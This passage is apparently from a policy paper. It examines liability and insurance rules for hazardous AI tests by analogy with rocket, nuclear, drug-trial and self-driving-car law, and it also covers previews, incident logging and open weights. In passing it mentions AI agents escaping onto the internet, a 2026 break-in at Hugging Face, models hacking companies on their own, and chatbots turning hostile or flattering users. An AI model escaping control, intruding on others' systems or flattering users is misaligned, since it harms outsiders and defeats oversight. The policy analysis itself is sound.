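Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, also wants the government to help create an insurance market, but for a different reason. The paper proposes four policy measures so that businesses can get insurance and adopt AI faster. Cheap cover for chatbots might serve that goal, but it would not compensate the victims of an internal test.

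How well insurance works depends on the liability rule. Weil and Arnold point out that insurance alone won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause, because a company with no liability has little to insure. Trout finds that insurance meant to improve safety works best with no-fault liability, or with a rule that makes a single company responsible for the harm. Under negligence, the premium reflects the chance that a court will find the developer careless, so it leaves out harm from careful tests. Strict liability lets the premium include that harm too, because the developer would have to pay for it. If the insurer charged for each test, the developer would see the price before deciding whether to run another.

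But a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. As long as a hacked company can't recover damages for copied data and lost working time under tort law, the developer's policy won't cover those losses either, however high its limit.

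## How does the law treat the test phase of other dangerous technologies?

US law rarely has a separate liability rule for tests. A company testing a rocket, a reactor or a self-driving car usually needs a license or permit and must show it can pay for accidents, but a stranger hurt by the test often still has to prove negligence. The rules for people who take part in tests vary much more. Partners in a rocket launch give up their claims against one another, while Germany guarantees volunteers in drug trials compensation even if nobody was at fault.

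### Rocket launches

A company that launches rockets from the United States needs a license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under the U.S. Code's *Liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, it must also buy insurance, or show that it has the money, to cover the "maximum probable loss" from outsiders' claims. The FAA calculates this figure for each license, counting any loss to outsiders that has at least a 1-in-10-million chance of happening. Actual losses could still be higher, according to the FAA's *Financial Responsibility* page. The law caps the required coverage at $500 million for outsiders' claims, plus $100 million for government property.

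If claims exceed a launch company's required insurance, the federal government can pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, but only if Congress provides the money and the company didn't cause the harm through willful misconduct. The company still owes whatever the insurance and the government don't pay, so its liability isn't capped. The government's promise was still untested in 2014, when GAO's *Commercial Space Launches*, a report by Congress's auditor, found that no outsider's claim had ever exceeded a launch company's insurance. China, France and Russia promised unlimited government cover.

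Everyone who takes part in a launch, including the launch company, its customers and their contractors, has to sign a waiver agreeing to bear their own losses, so a customer whose satellite burns up can't sue the rocket's maker. The waivers don't change what a company owes to outsiders, as the law firm Taft explains in *SpaceX's Starship Explosion Shows the Need for Robust Commercial Space Insurance*. Hyperdimensional is therefore only partly right to list SpaceX's launches among the innovations that a liability waiver made possible.

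Under the launch statute, ordinary tort law mostly sets the liability rule for harm to outsiders. Some states have treated rocket testing as abnormally dangerous and therefore subject to strict liability, but Texas, where SpaceX tests Starship, has long resisted that approach. That may be why 80 people living near the site have accused the company of negligence, gross negligence and trespass. They claim that launches have cracked walls and burst pipes, and one resident needs $100,000 of foundation repairs, according to *80 Texas residents are suing SpaceX* (Popa, 2026). The two sides have been arguing in federal court over whether to pause the exchange of evidence (Law360, *Texas Homeowners Say SpaceX Stalling In Rocket Noise Suit*).

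Foreigners get a better rule under the 1972 Liability Convention, which makes a country that launches a space object liable for the damage the object does on the ground in other countries, even if no one was careless. Debris from a failed Starship test in January 2025 fell on the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory, and hit a car (AccuWeather's *SpaceX cleared to launch Starship test flight after two explosive failures*). If the convention covers that flight, the car's owner wouldn't need proof of negligence, although the British government would have to make the claim. The Texas homeowners can't use the convention against their own country.

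The convention has also led to a payment for clean-up costs. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, mostly for finding and removing the debris, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without admitting liability. Hugging Face had similar kinds of costs after the July 2026 break-in, but a treaty on spacecraft is not a precedent for a claim about software.

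Developers of reusable rockets can apply for an experimental permit instead of a license. The FAA has to decide on a permit within 120 days, compared with 180 for a license. According to the FAA's *Experimental Permits for Reusable Suborbital Rockets*, the permit covers only research, crew training and tests needed to get a license, and the holder can't carry people or cargo for money. Permit holders must meet the insurance requirement, as licensees must, but only licensees are eligible for government help with claims above it. Starship's test flights have operated under a license, so they are eligible for that help.

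None of this has stopped risky testing. SpaceX had to carry $198 million in insurance for one early series of Starship tests, according to Business Insurance's *SpaceX insurance skyrockets*, and it kept flying. After two Starships broke up in early 2025, the FAA let the tests resume while its investigation of the second failure was still open. The agency had also just raised the site's annual launch limit from five to 25 (Spaceflight Now's *FAA clears SpaceX to launch its 9th Starship super heavy rocket*). ProPublica reports that falling debris forced pilots to change course suddenly, and that one plane with 283 people aboard ran low on fuel. The required insurance covers injury and property damage, so an airline that lost only time and fuel would probably get nothing.

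### Nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what a nuclear operator can owe after an accident. Congress passed it because companies were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, operators at first bought a limited amount of private insurance, and the government covered up to $500 million more at no cost to them.

The industry now pays for most of the protection. Each commercial site carries $500 million of private insurance, for which a site with one reactor has paid roughly $1 million a year. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors have to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The total comes to more than $16 billion, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Operators owe nothing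 beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims.

In exchange, operators give up some legal defenses. If the commission declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", they can't argue that they were careful or that the victim was careless. This amounts to strict liability, but the commission has never made such a declaration. It declined to even for the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the damaged reactor had entered commercial service only three months earlier.

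After the Three Mile Island accident, insurers immediately paid living expenses to families who had evacuated, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*, and eventually spent about $70 million on claims and legal costs. Guaranteed insurance can thus help victims even when strict liability doesn't apply.

The same act covers a commercial reactor's start-up tests and its later operation. University research reactors get more generous terms, because the federal government covers claims above $250,000, up to $500 million. A similar arrangement could let a nonprofit AI evaluator run hazardous tests without risking bankruptcy, but taxpayers would pay for any large claims.

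Damage from a major accident could far exceed the cap. The 2011 Fukushima disaster has cost Japan well over $100 billion, several times what the American pool could pay. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that capping liability does not limit the actual harm. Caps are also hard to remove. Congress meant the act to last ten years but has kept renewing it, most recently until 2065.

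### Drug trials

In a drug trial, the volunteers are the people most at risk. The German Medicines Act requires the trial's sponsor, usually a drug company or university, to buy insurance that pays for injuries even if nobody is legally liable. The policy must provide at least €500,000 for each volunteer who dies or becomes permanently unable to work. The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation requires every member state to have a system for compensating injured volunteers, but doesn't require that system to be no-fault.

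US federal law doesn't require sponsors to compensate injured volunteers. If a study involves more than minimal risk, researchers must say in the consent form whether volunteers will get treatment or compensation for an injury, but they don't have to offer either. A volunteer who wants damages generally has to sue and prove negligence or some other legal wrong. Federal rules do bar consent forms from making volunteers give up negligence claims. The user of an AI beta in case C has no such protection and can sign away some of her rights with a click.

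Compulsory insurance protects victims only if the required coverage is large enough. In 2006, six healthy men in London suffered organ failure after receiving TGN1412, an antibody that the small German company TeGenero was testing on people for the first time. TeGenero reportedly had £2 million of insurance, and the company went bankrupt within months. A small AI developer with one dangerous model could also go bankrupt and have too little insurance to compensate its victims.

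Once a drug is on the market, German law makes its manufacturer strictly liable for certain harmful effects, up to €600,000 per person and €120 million per drug. Both before and after approval, injured people can therefore seek compensation without proving fault. American patients mostly rely on negligence and product liability claims after approval, apart from special schemes such as the one for vaccines.

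There seems to be little public data on how much trial insurers pay out. Germany remained a leading country for industry drug trials for many years under its insurance rule. When its share later fell, drug companies mainly blamed slow approvals and contract negotiations. This is weak evidence that the insurance wasn't a major obstacle.

### Self-driving cars

California requires a company to get a permit before it tests self-driving cars on public roads, and to show that it can cover $5 million in claims through insurance, a bond or its own funds. It requires the same amount when the cars enter ordinary service. An injured pedestrian has to rely on the usual law of negligence and product liability at both stages.

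In December 2016, Uber started carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco but refused to apply for California's $150 testing permit, arguing that its cars still needed a human driver. After California canceled the cars' registrations, Uber moved them to Arizona rather than apply. Arizona required no such permit, and its governor publicly welcomed the company.

On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone.

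Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks for an undisclosed sum, so no court decided whether it had been negligent toward them. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The safety board blamed the crash mainly on her inattention, but also criticized Uber's safety procedures and driver supervision, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

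Arizona suspended Uber's tests after the crash, and the company stopped testing everywhere for about nine months. But its competitor Waymo kept testing in the state and launched a paid taxi service near Phoenix that December. Dozens of companies also got permits to test in California, so the permit requirement didn't end testing there.

The $5 million requirement looks low even for cars. In 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Press reports put her settlement at $8 million to $12 million.

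### How the rules compare

| Technology | Outsiders | Participants | Required cover | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launches (US) | Ordinary tort law, with strict liability in some states | Waive claims against one another | Maximum probable loss, up to $500 million for outsiders | Same rule, but experimental permits don't allow paid flights |
| Commercial nuclear power (US) | Fault stops mattering only after an officially extraordinary accident | Workers mostly rely on workers' compensation | $500 million per site, then the industry pool | Same rule and same cap |
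| Drug trials (Germany) | Ordinary tort law | Insurance pays without fault | At least €500,000 per death or permanent incapacity | Capped strict liability for certain harms |
| Drug trials (US) | Ordinary tort law | Usually have to prove a legal wrong | None under federal law | Mostly negligence and product liability |
| Self-driving cars (California) | Negligence and product liability | Backup drivers mostly rely on workers' compensation | $5 million | Same rule and same amount |

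### What an AI rule could borrow

Rocket and nuclear law mostly regulate the dangerous activity, whatever stage the technology has reached. Tests can be dangerous even after a technology is in use. The worst nuclear accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, happened during a safety test on a reactor that had been running for more than two years, and the operators had disabled safety systems for the test. An AI rule could similarly cover hacking tests with the safeguards off, including tests of models already on sale, so that a developer couldn't avoid the rule by declaring a model finished.

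If legislators wanted a lighter liability rule for AI experiments, they could apply it only when the developer doesn't charge users. Holders of experimental rocket permits can't sell flights, and California doesn't let companies charge passengers under a self-driving test permit. A similar condition would discourage AI developers from keeping the "preview" label on a paid product for years. It wouldn't stop them from using a free beta to win customers, so the rule might also need a time limit or a maximum number of users.

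The treatment of participants suggests different rules for cases B and C. A partner company in a limited preview is a bit like a satellite owner. It can negotiate, buy its own insurance and agree to bear its own losses. An ordinary user of a public beta is more like a volunteer in a drug trial, who can't judge the risks well and has little power to change the terms. Barring developers from making such users waive negligence claims would be a modest reform that wouldn't require strict liability.

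The outsider in case A resembles the homeowner near a launch site, who doesn't sign anything. Launch law ensures that the defendant is well insured, but it doesn't make the homeowner's case easier to win. Under a similar law for AI, the printing company with the wrecked presses would still lose if the developer had been careful. Legislators who want it to recover would have to add strict liability to the insurance requirement.

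Nuclear law offers less help with case D. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and they want AI companies to stay responsible for misuse too. The comparison fits a developer whose poor security lets criminals steal a model. But a developer that publishes the weights on purpose hasn't had a security failure, so the comparison doesn't settle who should pay for the attack on the hospital.

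Kierans and colleagues also see liability caps as a way to encourage developers to adopt strict safety standards, enforced through certification by a federal body. But in 1957 the government needed a cap to get companies to build nuclear reactors at all, whereas AI developers already run large numbers of tests without one. Because a cap would be valuable to them, the public should get something substantial in return, such as strict liability below the cap, guaranteed insurance and inspections.

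### Where the comparison fails

Because a rocket has a launch site and a planned path, the FAA can count the people and buildings below and close the airspace, and people who live near a reactor can evacuate. But a model that escapes onto the internet can reach computers almost anywhere, and nobody can warn their owners in advance. A physically separate network would give a test something like a fixed site, but developers can't run every test that way.

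A maximum probable loss is also much harder to calculate without a site or a path. *US Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* (2025) reports that even the FAA's method for calculating it has at times been outdated, according to government auditors. For AI, Hyperdimensional argues that there are no good quantitative models of catastrophic risk, and suggests pooled insurance like the nuclear industry's only as a long-term possibility.

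Legislators could avoid the calculation by choosing a flat amount, as California did for cars. If they chose too little, victims with valid claims could still recover the rest from the developer, provided it had the money. The mistake would be much more serious if the law also capped liability at that amount, because victims would then have no claim to the rest.

The nuclear pool would be hard to copy too, because it spreads the cost of an accident over more than 90 reactors. If six AI developers wanted a pool of $16 billion, each would have to promise about $2.7 billion. Alphabet could afford that, but many smaller developers couldn't.

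The United States also has no agency that licenses AI tests and sets their insurance terms, as the FAA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission do in their fields. Without one, a developer could decide for itself whether a test was dangerous enough to insure. Legislators could write an insurance requirement into a statute and let courts enforce it, but a court would usually get involved only after an accident.

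Rocket accidents are also hard to hide. Thousands of people may watch a launch, and anyone who finds Starship debris can guess that it came from SpaceX. Someone harmed by an escaped AI agent may not know whom to claim against, so a strict liability rule for AI would also need a duty to keep records and report escapes.

If legislators copied the rocket rules' wording about injury and property damage, the required insurance would not cover most of the losses that AI tests have caused so far.

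AI tests are easier to move than tests of cars or rockets, since a developer can rent computers in another state or country. Uber's move to Arizona shows that even a $150 permit can make a company leave. Liability is harder to avoid by moving than a permit requirement is, because courts often apply the law of the place where the injury happened. A developer that moved its tests from California to Nevada could still face a claim under California law if its model wrecked a printing company's presses in Los Angeles.

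## What would strict liability do to open research and gradual release?

Strict liability that applied only before release might lead developers to skip previews that would have revealed dangerous faults. Applying the same rule before and after release would mostly avoid this problem, but liability could still discourage developers from keeping records or sharing models with researchers. Evidence from older industries suggests that moderate liability doesn't reduce research overall, though heavy liability has driven some useful products off the market.

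### The case for gradual release

Developers release models in stages and learn from each one, an approach they call iterative deployment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for it in a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He recommended "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", and said that releasing weaker systems first would leave fewer situations where people have only one chance to get things right. Early, limited use should reveal faults while the damage is still small.

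In 2026 the leading developers also gave different users different levels of access. Under a program OpenAI announced in February, people who verify their identity can use its models for risky cybersecurity work, Ramakrishnan reports. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that send questions on some topics to a weaker model, because it thought Fable's hacking skills could otherwise "be misused to cause serious damage".

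Microsoft's Bing chatbot is a good example of how a preview can help a developer find and respond to problems. In February 2023 the company opened the chatbot to people on a waiting list, and in long conversations it became hostile to some of them or declared its love for them. Within two weeks Microsoft had limited conversations to five turns.

Previews can also give defenders a head start. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious security flaws, which the company's selected partners could start fixing before attackers had the model. Ramakrishnan notes that people may not learn how to bring out a model's full abilities until after its release, which is a reason to start with a few users.

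But small trials can miss faults. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. After the full release, the update flattered people and endorsed bad ideas so often that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

Developers may also do less testing if they expect to fix problems after launch. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week so it could launch GPT-4o a day before Google launched a model. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

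Gradual release also does nothing about accidents that happen before anyone outside the developer has the model, or in separate internal tests. For example, the June 2026 preview of GPT-5.6 couldn't have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face.

Nobody has released the same model both gradually and all at once to compare the results. The Bing case makes it plausible that previews prevent harm, but we can't use it to estimate how much.

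### How a strict preview rule could backfire

Suppose a preview would cause $2 million of expected harm but reveal faults that the developer could then fix. Fixing them would cut the expected harm after launch from $20 million to $5 million. Total expected harm would be $7 million with the preview and $20 million without it, so the preview is worthwhile.

Now suppose the developer is strictly liable for harm during the preview but liable only for negligence after launch, and that only a tenth of the harm after launch leads to payment. If it runs the preview, it expects to pay $2.5 million, of which $2 million is for harm during the preview and $0.5 million is for harm after launch. If it skips the preview, it expects to pay $2 million. Skipping the preview therefore saves the developer $0.5 million but increases everyone else's losses by much more than that.

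The table shows the results for other combinations, in millions of dollars, assuming that a tenth of the harm leads to payment wherever negligence applies.

| Rule for the preview | Rule after launch | Developer pays with preview | Developer pays without preview | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Negligence | 2.5 | 2.0 | Skip it |
| Strict liability | Strict liability | 7.0 | 20.0 | Run it |
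| Negligence | Negligence | 0.7 | 2.0 | Run it |
| Negligence | Strict liability | 5.2 | 20.0 | Run it |

The problem comes from applying different liability rules to the preview and the full release. A developer that faces the same rule at both stages has a reason to run the preview, whichever rule it is.

More generally, let d be the expected harm from the preview, R the reduction in harm after launch, and q the share of launch harm that the developer pays for. Under the mismatched rules, skipping is cheaper if

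d > q × R.

In the example, d is 2 and q × R is 0.1 × 15, or 1.5. If the developer had to pay for more than about 13% of the harm after launch, running the preview would be cheaper again.

Courts might raise the share above that level themselves. The Hand formula requires precautions like a preview that causes $2 million in expected harm and prevents $15 million, so a jury could find the developer negligent for skipping it. If skipping the preview raised the developer's share of launch harm from a tenth to more than an eighth, the developer would run it.

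A preview also has commercial value, since it can win customers and prevent an embarrassing launch. For a major model, this value could easily exceed $500,000. Strict liability is more likely to change the decision to offer a preview when the preview is risky and the developer expects to gain little from it.

Legislators could also limit strict liability to harm suffered by outsiders. If a quarter of the preview harm fell on outsiders and the rest on partners who had to prove negligence, the developer's total liability would be $1.15 million with the preview and $2 million without it. The rule would still fully protect a supplier whose computers were wrecked by a partner's preview agent, as long as the law allowed recovery for that kind of loss.

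### Other ways to avoid a pre-release rule

Developers might declare a model finished to avoid strict liability. To prevent this, legislators could define the pre-release stage by facts such as whether the safeguards are on and how much testing the developer has done, rather than by the developer's label.

If the rule covered previews and betas but not internal use, a developer could keep the model inside the company for longer. Ramakrishnan says developers mainly use internal models to speed up AI research, but might also use them directly to make money, for example by trading on financial markets. A company could profit from a model this way for months before any outsider could find its faults. Extending the rule to internal use would remove this advantage, although accidents inside a company are easier to hide.

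Moving tests abroad would help a large developer less, because it has plenty of US assets that a victim could collect from. The move would protect the developer more if it gave the test to a foreign contractor with little money and the victim couldn't show that the developer was also responsible.

### Testing, keeping records and disclosing accidents

Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model can do things such as hack into computers or help someone build a weapon. The tests can harm outsiders, and they also create evidence. A company that finds a danger can no longer say that it didn't know, and Ramakrishnan explains that a victim's lawyers can use the results to prove causation and seek punitive damages. AI companies therefore have a reason not to investigate too closely, as makers of toxic chemicals do. In many dangerous industries, regulators counteract this incentive by requiring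 tests and reports, but Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI development.

Strict liability would partly solve this problem. If a developer has to pay for harm whether or not it knew of the danger, knowing doesn't increase the compensation it owes and may help it prevent an accident. But a jury could still award punitive damages against a company that knew of a serious danger and carried on. Legislators could abolish punitive damages, but Ramakrishnan thinks that would have a serious drawback, since compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to be careful.

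Strict liability also gives developers a stronger reason to avoid evidence that their model caused an accident. Suppose a model under test does $10 million of damage to an outsider. The victim would have an 80% chance of tracing the damage to the developer with detailed logs, and a 30% chance without them. Suppose also that, with logs, a court would find a careful developer negligent 10% of the time and a careless one negligent 90% of the time. Without logs, it would find either developer negligent half the time.

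The developer's expected payments, in millions of dollars, are then:

| Rule and developer | With logs | Without logs |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, any developer | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Negligence, careful developer | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Negligence, careless developer | 7.2 | 1.5 |

Under negligence, logs save the careful developer $700,000 because they help it prove that it was careful. Under strict liability, that proof is no defense, and the logs cost it $5 million. The careless developer has a reason to avoid logs under either rule. In practice, logs also help staff notice an escape and stop it early, which might save more than the logs cost.

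Lawsuits can also bring facts into the open. To prove negligence, a victim must find out what the company knew and which precautions it considered. Strict liability makes much of that unnecessary. Some scholars prefer negligence for this reason, and Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private lawsuits helped start car recalls. But he doubts that strict liability would stop victims from investigating companies' conduct. Plaintiffs in the early ChatGPT lawsuits have already accused OpenAI of rushing its safety tests, because evidence of bad conduct can lead to larger damages.

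Some evidence from medicine suggests that disclosure affects how often people sue. For 20 years, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept some reports of injuries and malfunctions from about 100 categories of medical device in a database that the public couldn't see. Galasso and Luo (2024) used this to show, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, that public access to such reports substantially affected the likelihood of lawsuits. Presumably patients and their lawyers are more likely to sue when they can find out about similar cases.

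AI developers may reach the same conclusion from the lawsuits that followed OpenAI's detailed account of the Hugging Face incident. The lawsuits might have happened without the account, but a company lawyer would still have reason to recommend a shorter report next time.

The law could protect disclosure without removing liability. Federal law, for example, bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a plane crash in lawsuits for damages, but allows the use of its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI would let outside investigators write frankly about the causes of an escape. Victims would have the facts but would need their own experts to argue about blame.

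Legislators could also give developers a financial reason to disclose incidents. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that harms someone and didn't discover and disclose the incident, or didn't try hard enough to discover it. This would help most with accidents that somebody eventually traces to the developer and do little about the rest, which is one reason he thinks the law must directly require developers to investigate their models' risks, with independent experts checking that they do.

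### Open weights and untraceable attacks

A developer can log what a criminal does with a model on its own servers, but if the criminal downloads the weights, the victim may never learn which model was used. Ramakrishnan argues that this gives developers a perverse reason to release the weights, the riskier option, and that strict liability does nothing to offset it.

Suppose misuse of a model would cause $10 million of expected harm if the developer keeps the model on its own servers and $30 million if it publishes the weights. Victims can trace the harm to the model 80% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $8 million if it keeps the weights private and only $3 million if it publishes them.

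Under negligence, the developer pays nothing if it takes reasonable care and keeps the weights private. If courts consider publishing the weights careless, publication costs it $3 million, so it has a reason to choose the safer form of release. If courts consider publication reasonable, the developer pays nothing either way and no longer has that reason.

Sometimes the victim of an attack knows which model carried it out but not who was running it. *The Agents are Escaping*, a July 2026 newsletter, describes a hypothetical case in which an open Chinese model causes damage from an anonymous server. A victim who can't find the operator will be tempted to blame the model's developer, and the newsletter warns that this pressure could make companies much less willing to publish powerful models.

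Strict liability could therefore encourage open release if victims can't identify the model, and discourage it if they can identify the model but not the attacker. Attackers have strong reason to hide both the model they used and their own identity, and nobody knows which situation will be more common.

Discouraging open release would make some useful work harder. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) describe how open models let researchers and start-ups build tools for medicine, climate modeling and materials science without paying billions of dollars to train a model. People can also run open models on their own machines without paying for each use. Some safety research needs open weights too, because researchers who study how a model works internally usually have to inspect and alter its weights, which they can't do through an ordinary programming interface. Hugging Face used an open Chinese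 model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July break-in.

Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) warned that liability for what other people do with a model would probably hurt open developers the most, because they can't control its use. It also found little evidence that open models added much risk beyond that of closed models or existing technology. The warning about liability still holds, but the finding about risk is out of date now that models can break into well-defended companies by themselves. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* still opposes making developers liable for misuse, arguing that this would discourage open releases of the most capable models.

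Nobel and colleagues also recognize that once many people have copied and changed an open model, it is hard for victims to find one person to hold responsible, and companies can leave the public to bear the harm from misuse. An exemption for open models would write that outcome into law.

### Does liability reduce innovation?

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared what large American manufacturers spent on liability insurance in the 1980s with their research spending as a share of sales. At the sample's average level of liability, liability costs raised this share by 15%, but at very high levels they lowered it.

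A firm that pays for injuries has a reason to research safer designs, but if the payments become large enough, it may do better to leave the market. The study compared different firms at one time, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. Viscusi later wrote in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that cause and effect remain hard to separate. He is also much less optimistic about liability than a reader might infer from the 15% figure. He thinks courts treat new kinds of risk more harshly than familiar ones, even when the new product is safer.

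Medical implants provide better evidence of harm to innovation. In 1990, Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy after widespread problems with the implants. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer and had far more money. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed a similar pattern, and large suppliers began to stop selling materials to implant makers in general.

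In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019), Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose own failures might have reduced demand. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. American companies' patenting also fell significantly relative to foreign companies', which had better access to foreign suppliers, so the loss of materials was probably an important cause.

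By one estimate, the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting any benefit from fewer injuries. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers that didn't help design or make the implants. Patenting recovered four to five years later, though possibly for other reasons.

Galasso and Luo's 2024 study examined how lawsuits affect the companies being sued, using data on 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. During a major lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, a defendant became about 40% less likely to ask the FDA to approve a new product in the same category. The decline didn't spread to other categories, and it ended soon after the lawsuit did. The firms didn't file fewer patents, and the devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than their earlier ones.

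Their earlier research is consistent with Viscusi and Moore's. When US states made it harder to win malpractice claims against doctors, companies filed fewer medical device patents, perhaps because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment.

Garber (1993), in *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices*, found that liability encouraged safer device designs but also led companies to withdraw products that doctors generally considered beneficial. Viscusi gives the example of G. D. Searle, which spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending its contraceptive device. Annual sales were only $11 million, so the company stopped selling it.

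Vaccines are the best-known case. Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 after lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led some manufacturers to leave the market. Injured people now have to claim first from a public fund, which pays without proof of fault. The fund gets its money from a 75-cent tax on each disease a vaccine dose prevents, and has paid out more than $5 billion. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the act also bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

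According to Galasso and Luo, the economist Amy Finkelstein found 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines after three policy changes designed to increase vaccination. One was the 1986 act. The other two, a recommendation to vaccinate all babies against hepatitis B and Medicare coverage of flu shots, raised demand, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of liability.

A similar fund for AI could compensate the printing company with the wrecked presses even if the developer had been careful. But a flat tax doesn't reward a company for making its product safer. The FDA checks the safety of vaccines, but no comparable regulator oversees AI tests. An AI fund would need charges that rise with the risk, and someone would have to measure that risk.

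### How far these findings apply to AI tests

None of these studies compares strict liability with negligence. They look at how much liability firms faced, or at what happened after lawsuits or changes in the law. They also measure patents, research spending and new products, but the question here is how many hazardous tests and previews a developer would run. A company could easily keep filing patents after it stopped looking for dangerous abilities in its models.

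Most of the studies involve products that injured the people who used them. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that liability is often unnecessary for such products because customers avoid companies with a bad safety record. It treats liability to strangers separately. The printing company in case A was never the developer's customer and can't respond by taking its business elsewhere, so the case for liability is stronger there. Evidence that product liability sometimes does more harm than good is therefore a weak argument against compensating strangers.

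The size of the liability also matters. A $50 million payment is about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so a rare accident that cost this much would be unlikely to stop the company's research, but it could bankrupt a start-up. If AI companies respond as the manufacturers in Viscusi and Moore's study did, strict liability for tests might encourage safety research at the largest developers while driving small ones out of the field.

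### Academics, small developers and evaluators

Many small developers and academics give their models away. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) argues that they still have to take reasonable care, even though giving something to the public is generous and often very useful. He compares some people's assumption that free release should protect developers from lawsuits to charitable immunity, a doctrine that protected hospitals and other charities from negligence claims and that most American states abandoned in the 20th century.

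In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) makes a similar argument about ordinary software by comparing donated code with donated food and blood. Traditional tort law did not distinguish between donated and sold food. Legislatures later added limited protection. A 1996 federal law, for example, protects people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm.

Blood is an even more useful comparison. In 1970 the Illinois Supreme Court held a hospital strictly liable for blood infected with hepatitis, although nobody could reliably detect the infection then. Illinois and nearly every other state then passed or kept laws that ruled out strict liability for blood but generally let patients sue for negligence. Legislators feared that hospitals would otherwise have trouble supplying blood. A university that publishes a model with a flaw nobody could have found is in a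 similar position to that hospital. Choi's argument supports holding the university liable for carelessness, but it doesn't show that the university should pay for harm that occurred despite reasonable care.

Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, also wants the same legal standards for open and closed developers, with a narrow exception for non-commercial scientific research. The exception would help academics, but people outside the laboratory would then bear any losses that a careful experiment caused them. A public fund, or compulsory insurance paid for by a research grant, could compensate them without bankrupting the laboratory.

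Independent evaluators need different treatment because they test models that belong to much richer companies. If whoever runs a test is strictly liable, a nonprofit may refuse to run the most dangerous tests, even though its results would be more credible than the developer's own. The law could instead make the developer strictly liable and the evaluator liable only for carelessness. Nuclear law in many countries similarly makes a reactor's operator, rather than its suppliers, liable to victims.

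The implant study suggests a risk in this solution. DuPont and other large suppliers withdrew because implants brought in a small part of their revenue but exposed them to large claims. A developer earns little or nothing from an evaluator, so it might respond to strict liability by refusing access or allowing only tests that are unlikely to find anything dangerous. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where large suppliers could withdraw in this way.

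Exempting the developer, as Congress exempted the implant suppliers, would leave the victim to sue a nonprofit that probably can't pay. It would be better to make the developer liable for outside tests on the same terms as for its own and require it to give evaluators access. The developer would then gain nothing by keeping a hazardous test in-house and couldn't avoid liability by turning evaluators away.

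## What rules have been proposed, and which cases would each cover?

Most proposed rules would not make a developer pay for an accident like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The toughest American proposal applies only to catastrophes, the product-liability bills mainly suit models that people can already use, and the leading House bill on frontier AI safety doesn't deal with compensation. A Rhode Island bill comes closest, because its test is whether an AI system did something that would be a tort if a person did it.

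### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures on July 24, 2026, three days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would declare the "development, training, and release" of a frontier model abnormally dangerous, so courts would no longer have to apply the six factors.

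The bill covers developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), though each state could change that number. The model must also be capable of causing catastrophic harm, which the bill defines as any of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months
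- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, with no minimum cost

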